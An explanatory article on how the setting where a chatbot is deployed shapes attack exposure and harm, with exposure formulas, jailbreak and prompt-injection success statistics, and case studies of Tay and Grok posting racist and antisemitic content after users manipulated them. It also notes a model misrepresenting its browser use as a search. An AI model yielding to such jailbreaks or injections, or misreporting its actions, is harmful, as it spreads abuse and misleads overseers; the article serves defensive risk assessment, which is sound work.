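# Deployment Venue as a Safety Decision for Interactive AI Systems

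## What a deployment venue is

A deployment venue is the setting in which people encounter an AI system. The term matters most for interactive systems, meaning chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. A company can release such a system on its own website, inside a messaging app or a game, or through a social network account that anyone can address and whose answers everyone can read. Microsoft released Tay on a social network in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. xAI also chose a social network for Grok, which answers in public on X (formerly Twitter). The choice of venue partly determines who will try to make the system misbehave and who will see it when they succeed.

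A venue has three parts. The platform is the service that hosts the system, such as a social network, a messaging app, a game or the developer's own app. The audience is everyone who can use the system or see its output, and it is defined partly by their ages and how they got access. The interaction channel is the form of contact, which can be a public reply, private message, group chat or live voice. Changing any part changes the venue. For example, WhatsApp offers Meta's assistant, Meta AI, in both one-to-one and group chats, which are two venues on one platform.

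A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its model, system prompt and output filters, which are easily confused with the venue. The model is the trained program. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's messages, describing the chatbot's job and its limits. Output filters are separate programs that check the model's answers (and often the user's messages) and block the bad ones. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its catalogue of attacks that these filters can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

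A developer can carry all of these unchanged from one venue to another and still face a different risk. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a distinction from safety engineering. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a risk combines the chance that the hazard leads to harm with how bad that harm would be. A model's tendency to invent facts is a hazard that poses a serious risk when someone asks about an election and a slight one when someone wants a short story. In practice, developers often rewrite the system prompt when they change the venue, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change affected the model's behaviour.

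### How venues differ

Ladle, a hypothetical chatbot, answers cooking questions. Its developer tries it first in a closed test, then in a private messaging app, then as a social network account that replies whenever somebody tags it. The model, prompt and filters stay the same throughout.

| Property | Closed test | Private messaging app | Public reply feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are outputs public? | No | Only to the people in the chat, until someone shares a screenshot | Yes, to anyone who opens the thread |
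| Are users anonymous? | No, the developer has their names | Partly: an account needs a phone number | Often: a made-up name is enough |
| Who can call on it? | 200 invited testers | Anyone with the app, in their own chats | Anyone with an account, under anyone's post |
| Whose words does it read? | The tester's | The user's, and whatever group members send it | The user's, and those of strangers in the thread |
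| What ages are present? | Adults | Adults and teenagers | Adults and teenagers, with weak age checks |
| Who moderates? | The developer's staff, who read every log | Possibly nobody | The platform's moderators, plus everyone watching |
| How fast can the developer withdraw it? | At once, leaving nothing behind | In minutes, though old answers stay on phones | In minutes, though screenshots keep circulating |

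Two quantities depend heavily on these properties. Exposure is the number of adversarial attempts a system receives in a given period, and reach is the number of people who see one bad output.

The table simplifies public visibility. A public venue makes it possible for an output to reach a very large audience, but the typical output reaches far fewer people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) points out that most assistants on social platforms, such as Meta AI on Instagram, answer in private, and that Grok is the exception because any user can summon it into any thread. Yet in the paper's sample of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, the median Grok reply had 44 impressions and no likes. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) sampled Grok's threads differently and found an average of nearly 39 likes per reply. The difference in sampling may explain part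 of the gap, but a median of zero with such a high average is also what we would expect if a few replies draw most of the attention.

An audience also changes what users want. Migliarini and colleagues argue that people on a social network manage an identity in front of others, which gives them motives absent from private chat, such as performing and scoring points. They conclude that social media is "a threat model distinct from private chat interfaces". A threat model is an account of who might attack a system and how.

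Venues also differ in what the system takes in. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of the prompts to Grok were replies to an existing post, so a typical request concerned something another person had written. Messaging platforms tend to be more restrictive. According to *Bots*, the messaging app Telegram's guide for developers, a bot cannot start a conversation with a user, and by default a bot in a group sees only the messages relevant to it. Factly, an Indian fact-checking site, cites a WhatsApp help page stating that Meta receives only the messages in a group chat that mention Meta AI or that someone deliberately shares with it. Platform owners chose these settings and could change them.

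Privacy protects users but makes moderation harder. In May 2026 Meta announced an "incognito" mode for Meta AI on WhatsApp. By the company's description, reported in AP (2026), messages pass through a secure environment that Meta itself cannot access, and they disappear when the session ends. This protects a user who asks about an illness, but it also means that only that user can notice if the chatbot answers badly. On a public feed, other people see a bad answer, and some will report it while others spread it.

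Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, covers much of the same material in a checklist in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026). Online services answer yes or no to whether they are social networks, messaging services or games, whether under-18s use them, whether people can post anonymously, and whether they offer group messages, encrypted messages or livestreams. Ofcom cites a disinhibition effect, in which people grow bolder because other users cannot identify them, but notes that anonymity also protects whistle-blowers and minorities. The checklist concerns illegal content on services where people share things with one another, so applying it to people attacking a chatbot is an inference, though a reasonable one. Ofcom also concedes that social networks may appear risky for every kind of harm partly because researchers have studied them more.

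### Who meets the system there

An adversarial user deliberately tries to make the system break its rules, whether for fun, attention, protest or gain. In a coordinated attack, many such users share methods and targets. Engineers often distinguish security, which deals with deliberate attack, from safety, which deals with unintended harm. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026), a set of tests for AI agents that order food and book travel, notes this distinction but puts both under one heading because a deployed system faces both.

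Some cases are hard to classify. Migliarini and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over Grok's replies and then read the 366 that it flagged, about 0.09% of the total. They treat that rate as a lower bound because X may already have removed the worst cases. In most of the toxic replies, Grok was either playing a character at the user's request or swearing back at a user who had sworn at it. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal into English in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added, and Grok did. It is unclear whether this was an attack, since the user may not have known that any rule prohibited the request.

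Vulnerable users, such as children and people in a mental-health crisis, can come to harm even when nobody attacks the system. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a method for testing chatbots on simulated users with psychological difficulties. Tests of nine widely used chatbots showed that risks were common, varied with the context and typically built up over several turns of conversation, so checking single answers would tend to miss them. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) concludes from earlier research that uniform safeguards do not work, because psychological safety depends on the user and the situation.

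Most users are neither hostile nor especially vulnerable. They run into a fault by accident, as when somebody asks Ladle how long garlic keeps in oil and gets a dangerously wrong number. Some of the people at risk never use the system. Derczynski and colleagues include among the possible victims the people described in the generated text, who may not know that the text exists.

No venue is safe or dangerous for every user. A prankster has little incentive to misbehave in a private chat because nobody is watching, but that same lack of onlookers is dangerous for a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to the same chatbot every night. A public feed gives the prankster an audience. It also makes the teenager's worrying exchange visible to someone who might step in, though the teenager loses privacy. A developer that considers only hostile users will tend to underestimate the risks of private venues.

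### Attacks and tests

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safety rules. The attacker is the user, who needs only the ability to send messages. In prompt injection, as the term is used here, a third party hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a post or a web page, and the system follows them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. The victim is often the user.

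The venue determines which of these an attacker can attempt. In the closed test, Ladle reads only what its testers type, so a stranger has nowhere to hide an instruction. In the reply feed, a stranger can hide one in any post that Ladle reads before answering. Zheng and colleagues tested both routes on seven AI agents in a simulated environment. In shop and restaurant tasks, hostile requests from the user led four of the seven to break a safety rule more than 40% of the time. Hostile text planted in the surroundings, such as in a product description, worked less often, succeeding 16% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% with Gemini 3 Flash. The exact rates matter less than the fact that both routes worked, because none of the seven is among the strongest models today and booking agents are not chatbots.

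Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its faults. NIST cautions that such evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could find, and that they capture a model at one moment. These limits matter most in an open venue, where many people can keep trying for months. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The older model card records how a model was trained and tested, and its intended uses. Derczynski and colleagues find such documents valuable but too narrow for judging a deployment, because each one covers a model, whereas much of the risk comes from how the model is used. They would ask anyone planning a deployment who the expected user is and how public the outputs will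 be, among other questions.

### Assistants inside other services

A few years ago, a chatbot and its website were more or less the same thing. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) describes how people used to go to a dedicated site or buy a dedicated device, so the setting made it clear that they were dealing with a machine. Companies now embed the same kinds of system in phone lines, messaging services and other products where people have historically expected a human. Some people in these venues never chose to talk to an AI and may not realise that they are doing so.

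Embedding also means more venue decisions, because a single model may end up in dozens of venues. The firm that picks a venue is often not the firm that built the model. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of a model that one company releases, a second developer adapts, and a third party puts into an app or a customer-service line. They decline to say which of the three owes the public a risk assessment, but they hold that any model with wide reach or a risky use should come with careful documentation of the risks.

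### What counts as a formal assessment

Any company can say that it thought about where to launch. A venue risk assessment is something firmer, a written judgement with consequences, and it has to pass five tests:

1. Someone wrote it before the launch.
2. It names the venue: the platform, the audience and the interaction channel.
3. It estimates the hostile use to expect in that venue.
4. It can change or stop the launch.
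5. Outsiders can check it.

A report that Ladle refused 99% of harmful requests in red teaming would fail because it would apply equally to all three of Ladle's venues. A memo that passed might state that the developer expects several hundred attempts a day to elicit harmful output in public replies, mostly from people hoping for a funny screenshot, and that the account will therefore answer only approved users until the filters have gone a month without failing.

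British law already requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content before they make a significant change. Ofcom's examples of such changes include adding direct messages or livestreaming. The service must keep a written record and consider unintended uses, and Ofcom advises it to ask whether the change alters what bad actors can do or have reason to do. The largest services must also publish a summary of their findings. However, the duty covers only illegal content, and a chatbot can do a great deal of damage with legal output.

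Outside checking is probably the hardest condition to meet. Derczynski and colleagues see an inherent conflict of interest whenever an organisation assesses a model it provides, and they think standard methods and openness can reduce this conflict but not remove it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether an assessment took place. If a developer wrote a careful internal memo, delayed a launch because of it and published nothing, no one outside the company would know the memo existed.

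## How a venue changes the number of attacks and the harm they do

A rough estimate of how often attackers will succeed in a venue needs four numbers. N is the number of users, h is the share of them who are hostile, a is the number of attempts each hostile user makes in a given period, and p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Then:

Expected failures = N × h × a × p

The first three factors, N × h × a, give the exposure, and the venue largely determines them. The fourth depends mostly on the model, the system prompt and the filters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, with the total number of queries in place of N × h × a, and points out that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the failures they produce at scale. Ordinary users also cause failures by accident,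 but those need a separate calculation, with far more messages and a much smaller p.

A developer may care more about whether anything goes wrong at all. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^(N × h × a)

The average number of harmful answers is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model averages one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

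Expected harm is the number of failures multiplied by reach and by severity. Severity is the hardest of the three to quantify. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts a critical failure as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5, and argues that a credit-decision system and an internal search tool should have different failure budgets even when they run on the same model. The same principle applies to venues, but the scale looks too narrow for a chatbot because it makes the worst possible answer only six times as bad as a trivial one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of a deployment, avoids this problem by giving each class of failure its own probability. It caps the probability of the gravest classes and does not try to put a value on their consequences.

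### One chatbot in three venues

Suppose Ladle's developer enlarges the closed test to 1,000 people. It then considers two launches, one in a private messaging app and one as a public reply bot, each with a million users. All the inputs below are invented, the period is a month, and p is 1 in 100,000 throughout.

| | Closed test | Private app | Public reply bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
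| Hostile share (h) | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Attempts per hostile user (a) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Exposure | 100 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Expected failures | 0.001 | 1 | 9 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.1% | 63% | 99.99% |
| People who see each failure | 5 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Expected views of failures | 0.005 | 2 | 45,000 |

The private app and the public bot have the same model and number of users, but the public bot has nine times as many failures because its hostile users are three times as common and each tries three times as often. Reach makes a much bigger difference, because each failure on the public bot gets 2,500 times as many views.

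These results depend partly on the invented inputs. If hostile users were as common and persistent in the private app, it would also have nine failures, and the two venues would differ only in reach. The figure of 5,000 viewers per failure is high, given that the median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions, and it assumes that people spread a shocking answer much further than a dull one. With 44 viewers per failure, the public bot's failures would still get about 400 views, against two for the private app. Differences in severity could narrow or reverse the gap in harm, because a dangerous answer to one person in a crisis may do more harm than a rude joke that thousands of people scroll past.

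### Why small tests miss rare failures

The closed test receives 100 hostile attempts. At this p, it will record no failures 999 times in 1,000, and the developer will learn almost nothing from that result. By a standard rule of thumb, after n attempts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. So 100 attempts without a failure rule out only a p above roughly 3%, and at 3% the public bot would fail about 27,000 times a month. Showing that p is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure, or 3,000 closed tests of this size.

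Angell and colleagues repeatedly put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The strongest current models are much larger, so these percentages don't transfer to them, but a single refusal is weak evidence of safety for any model whose answers vary between runs. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found that more sampling exposes more failures, with much of the gain coming between a small and a moderate number of answers. Testers can therefore catch many failures by asking each question several times instead of once.

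A test can also miss entire kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. After every session, the method recalculates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The developer can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen limit, and the bound remains valid when testing stops this way. In a trial on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to get the chance below 10% at 95% confidence.

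That is a lot of testing for a loose limit. Li and colleagues also note that beta testers may use a system differently from the general public. Their method can correct for this if the developer knows how the two groups' tasks differ and the difference stays within bounds. Those conditions are hard to meet for a public launch. Reweighting the testers' sessions cannot reveal a trick that strangers will try but no invited tester ever does.

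A company that already runs a popular chatbot can also replay old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. The median forecast of how often a given misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), covers about 1.3 million conversations. One forecast was much too low. GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 21 times as often as predicted. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

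Replay works poorly for rare attacks. OpenAI says the method can detect behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. If each of the public bot's million users sends 30 messages a month, its nine failures occur among 30 million messages, or about one in every 3.3 million. Replay also requires past conversations, which a new venue doesn't have. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is encouraging for outside auditors, but predicting behaviour in one set of chatbot conversations from another requires less extrapolation than predicting it in a public reply feed.

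### Forecasting from a small test

Nobody can run a million-user test before launch, so the alternative is to extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This makes even a query that fails to produce a harmful answer informative. Two queries may both draw a refusal when asked once, although one would succeed once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

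Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. These scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, according to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Fitting a line to the highest scores from 1,000 queries and extending it gives an estimate of the highest score among 100,000.

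To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical method, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

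They also forecast an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n different queries succeeds when each gets a single answer. The formula is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the earlier at-least-one formula with a separate p for each query. Forecasts starting from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, which could be the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance of failure. Such a forecast is far better than a clean test result alone, but too imprecise to decide a close call about a launch.

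The forecasts scale up the number of queries but keep the kind of query the same, which is the more serious limitation for choosing a venue. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or a shift between the queries in the test and those after launch. A test in a private messaging app could support a forecast for the same app with 100 times as many users, but it would be weak evidence about a public feed, where the audience wants different things.

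Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even with no hostile intent, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also developed a way to estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model would need. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method would let a developer test many more of the phrasings that people in a given venue are likely to use.

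### What repeated attempts do

Researchers have studied the number of attempts per hostile user, a, more than the rest of the exposure. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent models 159 harmful requests, making small random changes to the text each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. With 100 altered versions of each request, the share rose to 41%, and with 10,000 it rose to 78%. The rise was regular enough that they could predict the result for 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Those models are long out of date, but later work has also found that repeated attempts make attacks more likely to succeed.

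The explanation for the curve has changed somewhat. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each harmful request has its own chance of success. Attackers succeed quickly on the easy requests and need many more attempts on the hard ones. Using 100 attempts per request, this model predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate ever followed a clean power law, and attributes the sharp rise that others reported at very large numbers of attempts to the limited size of their datasets. Extrapolating from a few hundred attempts to the millions that a public bot might receive is therefore still risky.

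A single value of p can mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the at-least-one formula would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The shortfall at 100 suggests that some targets are much harder than others. When many people attack the same target, the formula therefore tends to overstate the chance that any of them succeeds. The expected number of failures avoids this problem because it depends only on the average p.

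The venue also changes p. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, several booking agents broke a safety rule more than 80% of the time once attackers could tamper with the output of the agents' tools or with their standing instructions. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with access through the developer interface without a system prompt. A value of p measured in one product may therefore be badly wrong for another.

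Published values of p also depend on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that repeated requests unchanged and appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. When a model judged the content of the answers, the rate fell to 50%.

### Copying, publicity and patches

So far, we have assumed that hostile users don't learn from one another. In a public thread, though, anyone can see a successful prompt and the answer it produced. Hughes and colleagues found that a successful prompt worked about 20% of the time when they sent it again. The public bot's first failure comes after about 100,000 attempts on average. If 1,000 onlookers then copied the prompt once each, and it worked at the same rate, they would cause about 200 more failures, compared with the original estimate of nine for the whole month. A successful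 prompt in a private app can spread too, but only if the user posts it somewhere.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by contrast, found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout a public competition, even though participants could adapt strategies that had worked on one model for use on others. This supports the simple formula, at least for competitors, who have less reason than pranksters to share their best tricks while the contest is running. A small number of skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an average of 30 attempts per hostile user might include a few people who make thousands. If so, limiting how often each account can use the bot would reduce exposure far more than turning away ordinary users.

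Publicity raises h, a and reach together, so estimates based on averages are too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the public bot becomes a news story, and that this would triple all three. Views would then be 27 times higher, at about 1.2 million, and the expected number of views is 162,000. A developer that averaged each input separately and then multiplied would get 78,000, less than half that. The error grows with the size of the possible news story, which is the hardest thing to predict.

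Fast patching reduces the number of copied attacks that succeed. If 100 people an hour try the successful prompt and it works for 20% of them, a patch after one hour leaves 20 extra failures, while a patch after a day leaves 480. Patching the prompt doesn't undo the first failure. In many cases that is tolerable, since one rude reply does little damage, but for the gravest kinds of harm a single failure may be enough to cause a disaster. A patch may also block one prompt and leave others open, in which case p hardly changes. Developers can start patching sooner in a public venue, where onlookers are likely to report a failure quickly.

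Jones and colleagues suggest a way to act before the first failure. After launch, a developer could keep measuring the highest elicitation probability among real queries and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Because the queries would come from the venue itself, this method would also reduce the problem of testing on the wrong kind of user.

### Would a more robust model matter more?

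A model that resists attack is safer in every venue, so a developer that wants a million users could argue for reducing p rather than changing the venue. There is evidence of fast progress. In a Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, the success rate of prompt injection after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, and attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* also found no clear correlation between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it, and attributed the differences to the models. However, most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which is too narrow a range to reveal much. Even if the success rate stays the same as the number of attackers grows, more attempts will lead to more successful attacks.

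Because the formula is a product, cutting p tenfold does exactly as much good as cutting exposure tenfold. Robustness matters more when the developer can reduce p by a larger factor than a change of venue would reduce exposure and reach. Expected failures in the three invented venues show how this plays out at different levels of p:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Closed test | Private app | Public reply bot |
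|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The objection is right in the top row, where the chatbot will fail in any venue and the developer should fix the model before discussing where to launch it. The objection is also largely right in the bottom row, where even the public bot has less than a 1% chance of a failure in a month. The venue matters most when p is roughly between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 100, because the expected number of failures is then below one in the closed test and above one for the public bot. Both numbers are below one when p is lower than that range and above one when it is higher.

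Counting how many people see each failure weakens the objection considerably. In the example, moving from public replies to a private app keeps all one million users and cuts the views of failures from 45,000 to two. To reduce views that much on the public feed through robustness alone, the developer would have to lower p from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2.25 billion. A developer that cares about the number of failures, not who sees them, needs only a ninefold improvement, which seems readily achievable given recent progress.

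The developer would also have to know that it had succeeded. By the same rule of thumb as before, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Establishing a p of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million attempts without a success, which is more than a developer could practically run. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer can, however, check before launch whether replies are public and how many attempts an account may make in a day.

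## Launches on public social networks

The exposure formula implies that a chatbot replying on a public feed will fail more often, and in front of many more people, than the same chatbot in private. Events on X, formerly Twitter, allow a rough check. Tay posted racist messages there in March 2016. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and around the following New Year it edited photographs to undress people when other users asked.

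### What a case report can show

A case report describes a single launch in detail, usually after it has gone wrong. It can show that a kind of failure is possible and how quickly it happened. Tay failed within a day, so a developer planning a public launch should assume that a day may be enough. But case reports can't show how common such failures are, because journalists have little reason to write about a chatbot that has answered questions on a social network for a year without incident.

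The record of failures is also biased towards public venues, where anyone can search the feed and count the bad answers. We would therefore expect to hear more about failures on social networks even if private chatbots failed just as often.

The examples that circulate are also the worst ones. *no grok no*, a roundup of Grok's failures on the forum LessWrong, concedes that its examples are cherry-picked and somewhat engineered. Ordinary exchanges far outnumber them. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of such requests over the three months they studied. At that rate, 100 appalling replies in a week would be enough for a news story but only about one in 44,000 of Grok's replies.

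Systematic samples have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a short disaster. The dataset that Migliarini and colleagues collected has more than a million posts and runs from March to early October 2025, including the day of the antisemitic posts, the best-known failure of that period. Yet it seems to contain little or nothing of that failure, since their toxicity detector flagged no threats and no identity attacks in Grok's replies. In July they were gathering about 150 conversations every six hours, or around 400 during the 16 hours the fault lasted, and X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them.

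### Tay on Twitter, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. Tay was also a research project, since Microsoft expected it to get better at conversation by talking to more people. The main first-hand account is Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology that Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published two days after the launch. Microsoft already ran a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, without comparable trouble. Tay predates today's large language models, so its technical details are a poor guide to how a current system would fail.

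By Lee's account, Microsoft built a lot of filtering into Tay, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* reports that the team then chose Twitter because it seemed the best place to get a large number of people interacting with the chatbot. In the terms of the exposure formula, Microsoft chose the venue for its N, and nothing in Lee's explanation suggests that it estimated h, the share of those people who would be hostile.

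Lee wrote that within 24 hours of launch, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The chatbot posted offensive words and images, and Microsoft took it offline. Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, saying the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack.

Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. Microsoft came closest when a spokesperson said, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The Guardian, which O'Reilly quotes, reported that people had encouraged Tay to repeat slogans praising Hitler and calling the September 11 attacks an inside job. MIT Technology Review, guessing from outside the company, wrote that repeating users' comments "seems to have been what caused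 some of the trouble". TechRadar, like many others, wrote that Tay had learned its racist remarks from users.

If Tay merely repeated what people told it to repeat, the words were the attackers' own and Microsoft could have fixed the problem by removing one function, but if Tay learned from them, abuse it received in the morning could surface in a reply to a friendly stranger that evening. Some evidence suggests that Tay did more than repeat. According to eWeek, it started by parroting and went on to generate offensive messages of its own. MIT Technology Review's reporter, who had only teased Tay about pop music, got back a crude remark about Taylor Swift. That reply doesn't prove that Tay had learned from an attacker, however, because a badly filtered chatbot can produce such remarks without any attacker's influence.

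Launching Tay on Twitter helped its attackers. Anyone on Twitter could write to Tay, not only the young Americans Microsoft had in mind, and Tay used what they wrote to form its answers. In a private chat, nobody else would have seen those answers. On Twitter they were public, so people could copy the messages that worked, and a successful attacker got a racist post published from a Microsoft account. A columnist in Prospect compared the appeal to teaching somebody else's parrot to swear, and guessed that most of the culprits wanted amusement and had no political grievance.

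### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Some critics immediately blamed the choice of venue. Motherboard wrote that Microsoft seemed to have completely missed that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was milder in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016). She argued that Microsoft should have known better, because the established state of the art was better, but gave the company credit for owning its mistake.

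Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) made the fullest argument in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, which concerns "learning software", their term for software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stops changing at release, and somebody on the team understands the code well enough to trace an error to its cause, but learning software keeps changing in response to people the developers have never met. Its developers therefore can't be confident about how it will behave, and should expect to find weaknesses like Tay's. On this view, even without foreseeing the particular attack, Microsoft should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen and reduced the risk before letting the public in.

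All three had published versions of this argument before Tay existed, so they were not arguing only from hindsight. In 2008 they wrote that anyone who deploys an artificial agent, such as a bot on the internet, shares responsibility for avoiding harm, and that ignorance of what the agent will do is no defence. In 2011 they said they preferred such agents to be "boringly predictable". These warnings were about learning software in general, though, so a developer who took them seriously would still not have known from them that Twitter was a worse place to start than somewhere else.

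What they think Microsoft should have done is more useful for choosing a venue. They say Tay should have learned first from volunteers in a controlled setting, under a plan reviewed by something like a university's ethics board. They contrast Tay with Candid, a social app whose software learned from people's posts in order to score them and hold back the hostile ones. Candid's software never spoke in public, so when it wrongly blocked a post, the mistake affected one person. They also think staff should have read Tay's messages before anyone else saw them, at least for the first day. The attackers would then have had no way to tell whether they were succeeding and would probably have concluded that Tay was immune. Reviewing the messages, in their words, "would have removed a large public stage on which people could misbehave".

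They consider the defence that Microsoft shut Tay down very quickly. They answer that Lee's post leaves it unclear how closely anyone was watching, and whether Microsoft acted because of the messages or the outcry over them. This seems fair, but the defence has some force, because a bad launch that ends within a day does less damage than one that runs for weeks. Grok's image edits ran for more than a week before X restricted them.

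The proposal to review messages first is harder to apply now. At the volume Mei and colleagues found, Grok would be posting around 630,000 replies a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take reviewers about 220 eight-hour shifts a day. A company of xAI's size could pay for that, but replies would be slower, and speed is much of the appeal of a bot that joins a live argument. Reviewing every message for only the first day or week, with a limited audience, would cost much less.

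The distinction between learning software and other software is also out of date. A modern language model doesn't modify itself while people talk to it, so it isn't learning software by the 2017 definition. But its answers depend on the conversation, so hostile text there can steer them just as well.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had significantly improved Grok. The following Tuesday, Grok praised Hitler in its public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to PolitiFact, at about 6 p.m. Eastern time the account called its earlier posts an unacceptable error, and an hour later it announced that xAI was removing them. xAI froze the account that evening. Users could still talk to Grok in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

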